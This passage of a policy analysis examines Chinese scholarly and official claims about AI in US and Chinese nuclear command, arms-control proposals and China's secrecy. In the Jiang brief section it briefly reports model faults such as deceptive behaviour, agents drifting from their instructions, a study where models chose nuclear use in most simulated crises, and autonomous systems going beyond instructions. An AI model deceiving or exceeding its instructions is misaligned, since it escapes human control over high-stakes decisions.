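Liu and Li recommend that China talk to Washington, and they welcome the April 2024 agreement to hold the first government talks on AI. They also want China to speed up its own AI industry and modernize its national security system. By their own theory, those two steps would worsen the security dilemma, but they do not discuss this.

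Yang Nan's article in *Contemporary International Relations* (2025, no. 8) covers the same subject as these works. Neither its text nor an abstract seems to be openly available, so there is no reliable way to tell what Yang identifies as the cause of the danger, writes about US nuclear command or recommends. The article should therefore not count as support for either view.

### Danger from the technology

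Zhang Gaosheng is a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank. In April 2025 Zhang published an essay on AI and nuclear escalation in The Paper, a Shanghai news site. Only a brief summary of the essay is accessible, in China Brief. According to that summary, Zhang identifies several ways in which putting AI into any country's nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation. The summary mentions no American programme and no remedy.

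If the summary is accurate, a researcher close to the Foreign Ministry told Chinese readers about the danger without presenting it as mainly American. But the summary is only one English sentence and could easily have left out American examples found throughout the original essay, so the essay is weak evidence until someone checks the summary against it.

Other Chinese experts describe dangers that could arise without any American decision. China Brief reports a concern that terrorists or other third parties could use "smart intrusions" into computer networks to turn nuclear-armed countries against each other. Another concern is that someone could fake a video of a country's leaders and leak it to a rival's intelligence service. Better American policy on nuclear command would not remove either danger, but careful checking in both capitals would reduce both.

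China Brief also makes one article look like a consensus. It writes that "Chinese analysts" see American decisions to put AI into nuclear command as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, but it cites only a March 2025 publication from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. That publication is apparently Ding and Jiang's article, so China Brief doesn't add a second piece of evidence.

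### Danger from the rivalry

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, makes the clearest case that both countries are responsible in an essay on military AI. The essay is in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), the English edition of the Tsinghua collection. Qi writes that each side fears falling behind, treats the other's deployments as pressure and spends more to catch up, so both could "win the race but lose security".

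Qi thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which both sides only want to be safe. Here "neither side is motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo", because both hope to use AI to change the balance in their favour. This is striking from a Chinese scholar, since Chinese officials usually describe their country's forces as purely defensive.

Qi writes that the side with the stronger arsenal may be tempted by the chance to find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, while the weaker side may feel it has to use its weapons before it loses them. Qi does not name the countries, but the United States is plainly the stronger one. Unlike Ding and Jiang, Qi discusses the temptation on both sides.

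Qi argues that AI will enter nuclear command at many points in a large system of people and machines, rather than simply take over the launch decision, so governments have to manage the whole system. This applies to both American and Chinese nuclear command. Qi recommends talks on risk and no-first-use commitments, and credits both governments with some restraint, citing on the American side a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before they are developed or fielded.

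Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, writes in the same collection that both countries have a responsibility to reduce AI risks. But Xiao criticizes Washington's talk of "winning the AI race" and asks only Washington for "a shift in mindset". Xiao's essay concentrates on cyberattacks and biological weapons and does not discuss US nuclear command.

### Jiang's 2026 brief

*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) is a May policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group in Seoul that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Jiang reports that Chinese strategists see AI as a "double-edged sword". It could make nuclear command faster, better informed and more resilient, but it also brings the information overload and the risk of manipulation that he and Ding described in 2025. He also lists faults in the models themselves,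 such as deceptive behaviour and agents that drift from their instructions.

Jiang supports the last point with a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. That is a good reason not to let a model make the decision, which both presidents had already ruled out in Lima. It is weaker evidence against using a model to sort radar data or draft options for a human, although a planning tool with the same tendency might rank nuclear options too high.

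The AI section of the brief discusses nuclear command in general terms, without accusing the United States or mentioning any American programme. Jiang also admits that scholars have a limited understanding of how far various countries have applied AI militarily. A year earlier, he and Ding had shown much less doubt about the American case.

His view of a first strike also changed. In 2025 he and Ding argued that AI could tempt Washington to strike first. In 2026 he warns that leaders on either side may overestimate what AI can do, and singles out the belief that a sudden AI-enabled strike could paralyse all retaliation. He thinks classic deterrence will keep working as long as second-strike forces remain reliable. The two arguments are compatible, but he now treats the mistaken belief as part of the danger, and Chinese as well as American writers can spread it.

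Jiang makes eight recommendations to the two governments. They include reaffirming human control, better crisis hotlines, and even joint work on films about AI and nuclear weapons. Three of them show how identical promises can have unequal effects:

- **No attacks on AI in nuclear command.** Each side would refrain from hacking the other's systems or poisoning their data. Both would lose an option. Jiang notes Chinese concern about American plans to disable missiles before launch, while his 2025 article described Chinese forces meant to weaken an opponent's command network.
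- **No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.** The ban would begin in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and later become global. The first stage would probably cost the United States more, because China could keep such weapons at home and still be close to both areas.
- **Talks on nuclear posture.** Jiang reports the view of some Chinese experts that no first use makes nuclear command simpler and relieves time pressure. China already makes that promise, so only Washington would have to change its declared policy.

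Jiang cites a report by the AI company Anthropic to show that existing defences cannot cope with attacks by AI agents. The brief also omits that Anthropic attributed the attacks in the report to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, a fact that would embarrass Beijing.

### The September 2026 proposals

In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow there. It presents an American and a Chinese perspective side by side, so Jiang and Sisson did not necessarily endorse each other's proposals. Both had taken part in the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Brookings (2025) credits the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, with making the dialogue possible.

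The paper came out shortly before an expected meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the main proposals.

| Proposal | From | What it would forbid or require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authority over cyberattacks | Sisson | Only humans could start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure | Attacks that a human orders |
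| Red line on nuclear use | Jiang | AI could not decide independently to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning, planning and transmission |
| Red line on nuclear command | Jiang | AI could not attack nuclear command systems autonomously | Attacks that a human orders |
| Protection of infrastructure | Jiang | Safeguards for energy, finance and healthcare, among others | How far the protection would go |
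| Shared definition | Jiang | Both sides would agree on what "meaningful human control" means | The definition itself |
| AI incident hotline | Jiang | A dedicated military line for explaining incidents | Whether anyone answers |

Sisson and Jiang both warn that an autonomous system, whichever country owns it, could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The victim might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

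In his May policy brief, Jiang asked both countries to consider not attacking each other's AI in nuclear command at all. The September red line, as AsiaOne reports it, is narrower and rules out only attacks that a machine carries out on its own. A Chinese or American commander could still order an attack. Both militaries may find this rule easier to accept, but it would not help a leader who loses contact with the missile force and does not know whether a human ordered the attack.

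Even the narrow rule needs careful definitions. Chinese software might, for example, detect an intruder in a command network and trace the intrusion to an American military server. Blocking the intruder would presumably count as defence, so the software could do it alone, but disabling the server might count as an attack on American nuclear command and so need a human decision. If the two countries defined defence and attack differently, each could accuse the other of breaking the rule even though both believed they were following it.

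Jiang's request for a shared definition is useful because the dialogue has already run into this difficulty. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* says the American and Chinese teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could understand what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) points out that they had not agreed on a common one. The Chinese side had begun to spell out "meaningful human control", while the American terms did not include it.

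These proposals bind both countries equally on paper, but the hotline could work less well when Washington is calling Beijing. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and that Chinese officers cannot respond until the top leadership has settled on a position, which may take days. In a crisis that software can escalate in minutes, a hotline is of little use unless Beijing has authorized someone to answer it.

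The reported proposals also leave out what each side fears most. They would not stop the United States from using AI to find Chinese missile launchers, and they would not limit the growth of China's arsenal. They do not seem to include inspections either. Jiang conceded in May that his own measures "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances". Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

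### Audience, language and subject

Audience probably affects what Jiang emphasizes, which may partly explain the contrast between the two years of writing. A Chinese journal may favor an article that exposes American hegemony, while a paper written alongside an American colleague has to offer something both governments could accept. But the available texts do not show that language is the main reason for the contrast.

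Some Chinese-language scholarship, judging by the abstracts of two papers, does not present the danger as mainly American. Qi (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), sorts countries' relations over AI by how serious a risk is and how easy it is to identify, and includes the control of strategic nuclear risk as one case. In the same issue of Peking University's journal, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Avoiding the trap of the nuclear analogy"), warn that treating US-Chinese competition over AI as a new Cold War oversimplifies the world and overlooks other countries. Tsinghua also published a Chinese edition of its 2026 collection, which includes Qi's essay on military AI.

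Writing in English does not stop Chinese scholars from blaming the United States, as the English abstract of Ding and Jiang's article shows. Jiang's English brief criticizes Starlink, the American satellite network, at length and relays Chinese fears about American cyber operations, then treats AI even-handedly a few paragraphs later. The brief has the same readers and language throughout, so neither can explain the change in tone. In August 2026, Jiang told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine, that the Cold War superpowers built the nuclear order partly to protect "their hegemonic status".

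The choice of subject may explain more. Ding and Jiang had a grant to study AI in American nuclear forces, which would probably lead them to write mostly about American dangers. When Brookings asks a scholar for a Chinese perspective on human control, the result will probably be mostly about rules for both countries. Timing could matter as well, because Jiang's 2026 papers came out around the time the two presidents agreed to resume talks on AI. The views of his co-author on the 2025 article may also account for some of the difference.

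A simple count of Chinese and English papers could therefore mislead. In a made-up example, 80 per cent of papers about American military AI and 20 per cent of papers about AI risk in general blame the United States, and these rates are the same in both languages. If 100 Chinese papers are split evenly between the two topics, 50 of them blame the United States. If only ten of 100 English papers are about American military AI and the rest are about AI risk in general, 26 do. Blame looks almost twice as common in Chinese only because more of the Chinese papers are about American military AI.

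A fair test would compare Chinese and English papers by the same scholars, on the same subject and from about the same time. The European Leadership Network's (2023) bibliography of Chinese writing on AI and nuclear command could supply a starting list, though work from the past three years would have to be added. Readers unaware of the study's purpose would record what cause each paper gives for the danger, whether it cites a specific American programme, and what it recommends to each government.

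If the audience matters most, the same scholar should blame Washington more in papers for Chinese readers, even when the subject and year are the same. If the subject matters most, that difference should shrink or disappear. If diplomacy matters most, papers in both languages should have softened after May 2026. Comparing the two editions of the Tsinghua collection line by line would be an easy first step, because they have the same authors, subjects and date. Editors and reviewers at Chinese journals could also say whether they ask for criticism of the United States or scholars add it on their own.

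## Official Chinese claims about US responsibility, 2025–2026

The Chinese government blames the United States for a growing danger of nuclear war and also warns that military AI could upset strategic stability. It set out this position in five official texts between October 2025 and May 2026: an arms control white paper, two speeches to the UN General Assembly and two to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government does not blame American AI for nuclear risk in any of them, nor does it mention AI in American nuclear command.

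### The white paper

The most authoritative text is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office published in November 2025. It was China's first white paper on arms control since 2005, as China analyst Rust notes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025).

The white paper names the United States when it compares defence budgets and when it criticizes the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. In its harshest criticism, it refers instead to "a certain country". This is clearly the United States, because the country withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and is building the Golden Dome missile defence system.

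The white paper says this country seeks "absolute strategic superiority", keeps a massive nuclear stockpile and is strengthening its ability to fight a nuclear war, resulting in "rising risks of global nuclear conflicts". The passage blames no other country, so it comes close to calling the United States the main source of nuclear danger in general.

In the next sentences, the government writes that missile defence is advancing rapidly, that military uses of space, cyberspace and AI are developing fast, and that together they are changing the balance between offence and defence. No country is the subject of these sentences. A reader may apply the preceding accusation to AI as well, but the government did not write that accusation about AI.

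The white paper treats missile defence differently from AI. It first lists missile defence among the general trends, then later accuses the "certain country" of pursuing Golden Dome "without restraint". AI also gets its own section later on, but that section makes no similar accusation. It calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI, to ensure that humans bear ultimate responsibility, and to keep all relevant weapon systems under human control.

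That section does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and Yuan noticed the same omission in China's 2021 position paper on military AI, so the official wording on this point had not changed in four years. The white paper's nuclear section discusses only China's own command systems and does not mention AI.

The white paper also omits the Lima agreement, in which Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only commitment China had made on AI and nuclear weapons. The omission is surprising because the paper lists other evidence of China's restraint, including a 1998 declaration that China and the United States would not target nuclear weapons at each other. The Lima agreement may have seemed too informal to list, though the 1998 pledge was also only a declaration.

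### Speeches at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats sometimes name the United States directly. In May 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published a statement to a preparatory meeting for the treaty conference that described the US nuclear arsenal as one of the world's largest. That October, Sun Xiaobo (2025), the head of the ministry's arms control department, spoke to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. In *Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo*, he accused the United States of undermining strategic stability through its nuclear arrangements with allies, its missiles in Asia, Golden Dome and plans to put weapons in space.

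Sun turned to AI several paragraphs later, alongside space and cyberspace. He complained that there were too few rules, without blaming anyone, and said the United Nations should be the main place to discuss them. He had already criticized the United States by name, so politeness is unlikely to explain his silence about American AI.

Two other Chinese speeches at the same session followed this pattern. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) warns of "huge risks" from military AI and calls for restraint without mentioning the United States. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, came a little closer to the nuclear question. In the Chinese text of *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (2025), he said that military AI might have far-reaching effects on strategic security and that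 regulating it would help prevent an arms race. He criticized a "certain country" in the same speech, but over cybersecurity.

AI no longer appeared in the two speeches at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where governments assess how well the treaty is working. On 29 April, Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control, accused "one certain country" of playing up the danger from other nuclear powers to justify spending "trillions of dollars" on its own forces (Sun, 2026). Two days later, in the conference's committee on disarmament, the Chinese Delegation (2026) criticized "a certain nuclear superpower" for modernizing its bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, developing low-yield weapons and preparing to use nuclear weapons in combat.

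| Text | How it refers to the United States | What it covers on AI | What it criticizes in US nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, general debate, October 2025 | By name | Lack of rules for military AI | Allied arrangements, missiles in Asia, Golden Dome |
| First Committee, conventional weapons, October 2025 | Not at all | Risks of military AI | Nothing |
| White paper, November 2025 | Mostly as "a certain country" | Military AI, human control of weapons | Stockpile, nuclear policy, missile defence |
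| Treaty conference, general debate, April 2026 | As "one certain country" | Nothing | Cost of modernization, missile defence, forward deployments |
| Treaty conference, disarmament committee, May 2026 | As "a certain nuclear superpower" | Nothing | New delivery systems, low-yield weapons, war-fighting plans |

The "trillions of dollars" presumably include the new American command system, but Sun did not single it out. None of the five texts cites STRATCOM or an American officer's remarks about AI.

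China's demands also indicate what worries its government. It wants the United States to stop building global missile defences, pull back its forward-deployed missiles, cut its arsenal, bring home nuclear weapons stationed abroad, and negotiate a treaty on no first use. None of these demands would prevent the United States from putting AI into any part of its warning and command systems.

China may have made stronger claims since May 2026, for instance at the First Committee's session that autumn. Foreign and Defence Ministry spokespeople may also have been blunter with reporters about American military AI, though such remarks would carry less weight than a white paper.

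### The abstention on AI in nuclear command

In October 2025, Mexico proposed a First Committee resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which gave China a good opportunity to connect AI with American nuclear policy. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Mexico's delegate assured other governments that the text set up no new process and would cost nothing.

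The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to RSIS (2026). The United States and Russia had also opposed a broader resolution on military AI in the committee, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

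The United States had voted against a UN text on the same danger that some Chinese scholars attribute to it. China did not mention the vote in either of its speeches at the treaty conference five months later. China's own abstention would have made the criticism awkward, and Russia, which China rarely criticizes on nuclear matters, had also voted against the text.

The vote does not reveal why China abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the countries that explained their votes, and only the wording of that explanation could settle the matter. Other governments had quite different objections, which UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records:

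- Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and the opportunities of AI.
- India said humans would decide on any use of its nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology.
- Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on one paragraph, which it thought confused ordinary digital faults with weaknesses specific to AI.

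India's position would suit China well, though this is a guess based on what China has accepted elsewhere. India accepts human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Xi did in Lima, and leaves room for AI in warning and planning. Ding and Jiang also recommended that China use AI in its own warning and command systems.

The white paper suggests another possible reason for China's lukewarm vote, and for its silence when Paul Dean asked for a promise of human control in 2024. In it, China objects to the hypocrisy of "inciting confrontation and creating crises while calling for the reduction of nuclear risks". It also says that no single set of risk-reduction measures can suit every nuclear power, and that the way to reduce the danger is to give up first-use policies. On this view, a rule about AI in nuclear command deals with a minor danger and leaves the main one unaddressed.

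Egypt's delegate, who supported the resolution, faulted the nuclear-weapon states as a group rather than one country. The delegate regretted that they had chosen to "turn their back" on Mexico's attempts to find common ground.

### The special responsibility of the largest nuclear powers

China's main argument about American responsibility is much older than its concern about AI. China says the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should be the first to make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. The other nuclear powers would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". China adds that reductions must preserve strategic stability and leave every country as secure as before, a principle diplomats call "undiminished security for all".

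In his April speech, Sun said that General Assembly resolutions and earlier treaty conferences had endorsed the duty of the largest powers to lead. India expressed a similar view when it explained its votes in November 2025. Its delegate supported negotiations among the states with the largest arsenals and cited the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, held in 1978.

Suppose two countries have 4,000 warheads each and a third has 600. If each gives up 500, the first two still have 3,500 each, but the third has only 100 and may no longer be able to retaliate after a first strike. Equal cuts would not leave all three equally secure, so it is reasonable to ask the larger powers to make cuts first.

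China's claim that disarmament is mainly the responsibility of the United States and Russia would be harder to sustain if the size of the three arsenals converged, for example if those two countries went down to 2,000 warheads while China built up to 1,500. The white paper does not say how far the largest powers must cut before conditions would be ripe. In the First Committee, the American delegate said that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War and could not claim to be preventing an arms race.

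China also increasingly directed the argument at the United States alone. The white paper refers to "countries" with the largest arsenals, which means Russia as well as the United States. In April 2026, Sun used the plural when he stated the principle, but then accused the United States of trying to shift its responsibilities "as the country with the largest nuclear arsenal" onto others. By most independent counts, Russia's arsenal is larger. Sun also urged Washington to consider Russia's proposal for what should follow New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

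Sun made that accusation while rejecting an American proposal for multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability. He said that attempts to shift the responsibility for disarmament would lead nowhere and that China had "no interest in them". In October 2025 Sun had listed China's "willingness to engage in dialogue on strategic risk reduction" among the policies that would not change. The corresponding item in his April speech was China's efforts to reduce strategic risks, with no mention of dialogue. The omission is consistent with his rejection of talks, but it may come from the translation, so it is weak evidence of a change in position.

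### How AI joined the argument

Official Chinese texts mention AI in this argument in two places, but neither passage claims that the United States has a special responsibility for AI.

The first is the balance between offence and defence. China could conclude that any bargain on arsenals must cover American AI, because a cut in warheads might not make China safer if American tracking improved at the same time. Ding and Jiang's analysis suggests this conclusion. The government has said only that AI, missile defence and other technologies pose "new challenges" to stability.

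The second is the request for prudence from "especially major countries". Like the nuclear argument, it assigns more responsibility to more powerful states. The nuclear argument exempts China, whose arsenal is still much smaller than the two largest, but the AI request includes it. The white paper ends by promising that China will "take on its responsibility as a major country", so by its own wording the government has accepted a share of the responsibility for military AI.

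The nuclear argument would be hard to apply more fully to AI, because governments can compare arsenals by counting warheads but have no agreed measure of military AI. The United States might rank first in advanced chips but not in number of drones, and the phrase "major countries" avoids having to choose between such measures.

Chinese officials' complaints about other countries' behaviour on AI are mostly about access to technology. The State Council Information Office wants to eliminate "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", and Sun asked the First Committee for something similar. Both were probably referring mainly to American export controls, which the Chinese delegation had also criticized at the Geneva talks in 2024. On this evidence, Beijing's chief grievance about American AI policy is that it keeps chips and other technology from China.

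China has also stayed cautious about rules that others draft. China and the United States both declined to join a declaration at the third international summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, presented China's idea of "human-centered" military AI and, again addressing all countries, called for prudence.

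### Did the scholars influence the officials?

Ding and Jiang published their article in March 2025, eight months before the white paper. Both texts accuse the United States of pursuing absolute superiority and say that AI is changing the balance between offence and defence. The article could have influenced the white paper, but the similar wording is weak evidence that it did.

Chinese officials used the phrase about superiority before the article appeared. In November 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of seeking "absolute strategic advantage", and most of his other complaints reappeared in the white paper. The two scholars may have taken the idea from the ministry, or the scholars and the ministry may both have drawn on phrases that Chinese writers have used for years. China's position paper had also included human control of weapons since 2021.

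An official text containing an idea distinctive to the scholars would be much better evidence. But none of the five official texts contains Ding and Jiang's argument that human control would become a formality, Jiang's later proposal to rule out attacks on AI in nuclear command, or the 90-second claim by two military researchers.

Officials may still have read the scholars' work or heard from them in private. Chinese white papers do not normally credit academics, so the lack of a citation does not rule out influence. But the public texts contain no trace of it on this subject, and where the wording overlaps, the official version often came first.

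The Chinese government says that the United States is raising the risk of nuclear war and that military AI threatens stability. It had not said in any of these texts that American AI is more dangerous to nuclear stability than Russian or Chinese AI, although some Chinese scholars have. Foreign readers can easily infer from the two official claims that Beijing sees American AI as the main danger, and they have sometimes attributed that view to it, as Yuan did by citing Ding and Jiang in an account of Beijing's position.

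### The Trump–Xi meetings in 2026

In May 2026, within weeks of Sun's speech at the treaty conference, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI, according to Xiao and her colleagues at Tsinghua. China was refusing a US proposal for nuclear talks while agreeing to discuss AI with the United States. Kurt Campbell had suggested in 2024 that China might do this, because talks on AI would not require it to limit its arsenal.

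The agreement to resume talks does not show that the two presidents discussed AI in nuclear command, or that Trump repeated the commitment Biden made in Lima. Neither government mentioned AI in nuclear command in its account of the first round in Geneva. A collection by Tsinghua scholars is also not a substitute for an official Chinese account of what the presidents achieved.

The Lima commitment has survived a change of American president if both governments' readouts of the May meeting, and of the further meeting expected that autumn, include a phrase about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the readouts mention only AI risks or a new round of talks, each government could interpret the result as it liked, and the 2024 wording would remain the only agreement between the two countries' leaders on AI and nuclear weapons.

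## China's own record on AI in nuclear command

The best American reply to the Chinese claim is that China is researching and buying the same kinds of tools but publishes far less about them. On this view, Chinese writers blame the United States partly because they can read American plans but not Chinese ones. China answers that it will never use nuclear weapons first, that its arsenal is much smaller, and that a weaker power needs secrecy.

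### Who publishes what

American scholars of Chinese nuclear command have almost nothing comparable to the speeches by General Cotton, Pentagon budget requests and government audit reports that Chinese scholars can read about the American system. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) finds that the United States publishes the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China "a distant second". Researchers have to infer even the basic route of a Chinese launch order. According to one outside report that Saalman cites, the order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units.

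Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records on military AI. Its report, carried by BusinessWorld, says China treats the workings of these systems and the extent of their deployment as state secrets.

Chinese authors can therefore document American plans, while foreign analysts have to infer China's and can be badly wrong. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's nuclear stockpile to double from the low 200s within a decade. By 2024 it was in the low 600s of warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

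The United States is not fully open either. In an RSIS commentary, Mennesson and Harjani call both countries opaque about AI in NC3. They note that neither the Trump administration's AI Action Plan nor China's 2025 plan for global AI governance discusses the subject, and ask whether the omission reflects inattention or deliberate ambiguity. Trump also decided to skip the Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which Biden promised to keep a human in the loop.

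This judgement is compatible with Saalman's ranking. Washington publishes a great deal about the systems it is buying, but much less about what AI will do inside them.

### Why counting projects does not work

Suppose the United States has 20 projects that put AI into nuclear command and publishes 16 of them, while China has 30 and publishes three. A researcher who counts published projects will find more than five times as many American ones, although China has 50 percent more projects in total.

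Even the true totals would not show how the dangers compare. Fifteen programs that predict when a radio will need repair are probably less dangerous than one that selects which warnings an officer sees. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) concludes that the risk depends on exactly how AI is used, by whom and for what purpose.

An American could use the same faulty method against China. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. No public list of American nuclear AI projects is nearly as long. But the Chinese requests include some for virtual reality and translation software, and the collection contains no classified documents or major weapons systems. Probasco and colleagues declined to count the requests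 by military task because the result could be misleading.

Counting documents also penalizes whichever government publishes more, which would give both governments a reason to publish less.

### What is known about China

No known official Chinese text says that AI has a role in the country's nuclear command. The closest passage, in the November 2025 white paper, says that China is improving "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response" but does not mention AI. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* notes that the passage also does not confirm American claims about launch on warning.

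Other evidence comes from American intelligence, procurement notices and Chinese research. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) surveys the research on warning systems. Yuan finds Chinese interest in AI for early warning, command and decision-making in both conventional and nuclear forces.

| Area | Evidence | Kind of evidence | Source |
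|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and command | Improvements to early warning, command and rapid response, with no mention of AI | Official | White paper, quoted by the Arms Control Association |
| Warning | Satellites that reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes | US government assessment | U.S. Department of Defense |
| Warning | Machine learning that merges data from several sensors to identify ballistic missiles | Technical research, much of it by PLA-affiliated authors | Richter and Tom |
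| Decisions | AI that suggests responses to a nuclear threat | Scholarly proposal | China Brief |
| Decisions | Software that forecasts world events and supports strategic decisions | Procurement | Probasco and colleagues |
| Finding submarines | AI that recognizes underwater targets from sonar data | Procurement | Probasco and colleagues |
| Finding submarines | Underwater drones that watch the narrow passages missile submarines must use | Scholarly proposal | China Brief |
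| Missiles | AI that helps missiles tell targets from background clutter | Procurement | Probasco and colleagues |
| Missiles | AI that helps China's missiles dodge defences | Press report on Chinese studies | Stanciuc |

The last row comes from the November 2026 New York Times review that reported the 90-second claim. Missiles that can evade defences would make Chinese retaliation more certain, which a country with a small arsenal would want, but they have little to do with how a leader decides to launch.

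None of these items proves that AI is already working inside China's nuclear command. The procurement notices show what PLA units wanted to buy, and most were for small sums with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments. But they show that the PLA wants to find American submarines in much the same way Chinese researchers fear the United States will find Chinese missiles.

Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This is concerning because officers may find it hard to overrule software that is meant to make up for weaknesses in their own judgement.

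### The problem of merged warnings

Richter and Tom think China probably has no equivalent of the American two-sensor rule, which guards against false alarms by requiring two different types of sensor to confirm an attack. China now has both the infrared satellites and the radars it would need for such a rule, but Richter and Tom think the PLA would rather use technology to reduce false alarms than adopt safeguards that slow its response.

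Merging data can smooth out noise in one sensor and keep the system working if another fails, but it can also hide which sensor raised the alarm. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently of each other. If both must agree, a false warning gets through about once in a million days, or roughly 2,700 years. If the software merges the data and either sensor can trigger a warning alone, that happens about every 500 days. Well-designed software would give false warnings less often, but an officer who sees only the combined result cannot tell how good the design is.

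Some Chinese sources suggest that the PLA worries more about missing an attack than about false alarms. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese writings on AI, which found that Chinese writers concentrated on missed detections, unlike American military analysts. They also report praise for a Rocket Force research official who removed security measures that had slowed command and control.

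Other sources are more cautious. In 2021 an expert in *PLA Daily* used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom consider such automation unlikely in China. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, warned in 2024 that if all the major powers raised their nuclear readiness, there would be more false alarms.

The conclusion about the missing rule is uncertain because Richter and Tom rely largely on Chinese journals, where a secret rule would not necessarily appear. Hays worries that American plans could also lose separate confirmations, so the problem is not unique to China. Outsiders know the American rule, however, and can ask whether new software will preserve it.

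### The case for secrecy

China's defence of its record starts with its no-first-use policy. The argument is that a country that retaliates only after missiles have landed has time to discover a mistake in its software.

The second argument is that better target-finding threatens a small arsenal far more than a large one. RSIS puts China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 for the United States and 4,300 for Russia.

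This weakness leads China to keep details of its nuclear forces secret. If it published the location of its launchers, the coverage of its radars or the time its crews need to launch, an attacker could plan around them. China also believes that its ability to retaliate makes the world safer. Rust reads the white paper to mean that a secure Chinese force stabilizes international tensions, possibly because it makes a disarming first strike less likely.

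These are good reasons to hide launchers, but they don't justify secrecy about every safety rule. The United States has disclosed its two-sensor requirement without telling an attacker how to defeat the sensors. China could likewise say whether people check each sensor separately before a warning reaches its leaders.

China's secrecy about launch on warning is easier to justify, because an attacker who does not know whether China would launch before incoming warheads hit cannot count on destroying its missiles in their silos. The United States keeps its own intentions ambiguous for a similar reason.

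### The critics' answer

Critics reply that China is giving up the posture that made these arguments convincing. The U.S. Department of Defense says China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", the Pentagon's term for a form of launch on warning. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles very likely meant for this. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, which the Pentagon takes as a sign that the PLA could launch quickly from silos.

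If the Pentagon is right, Chinese leaders would face the same time pressure as an American president, and China's no-first-use policy would not give them more time to detect a mistake.

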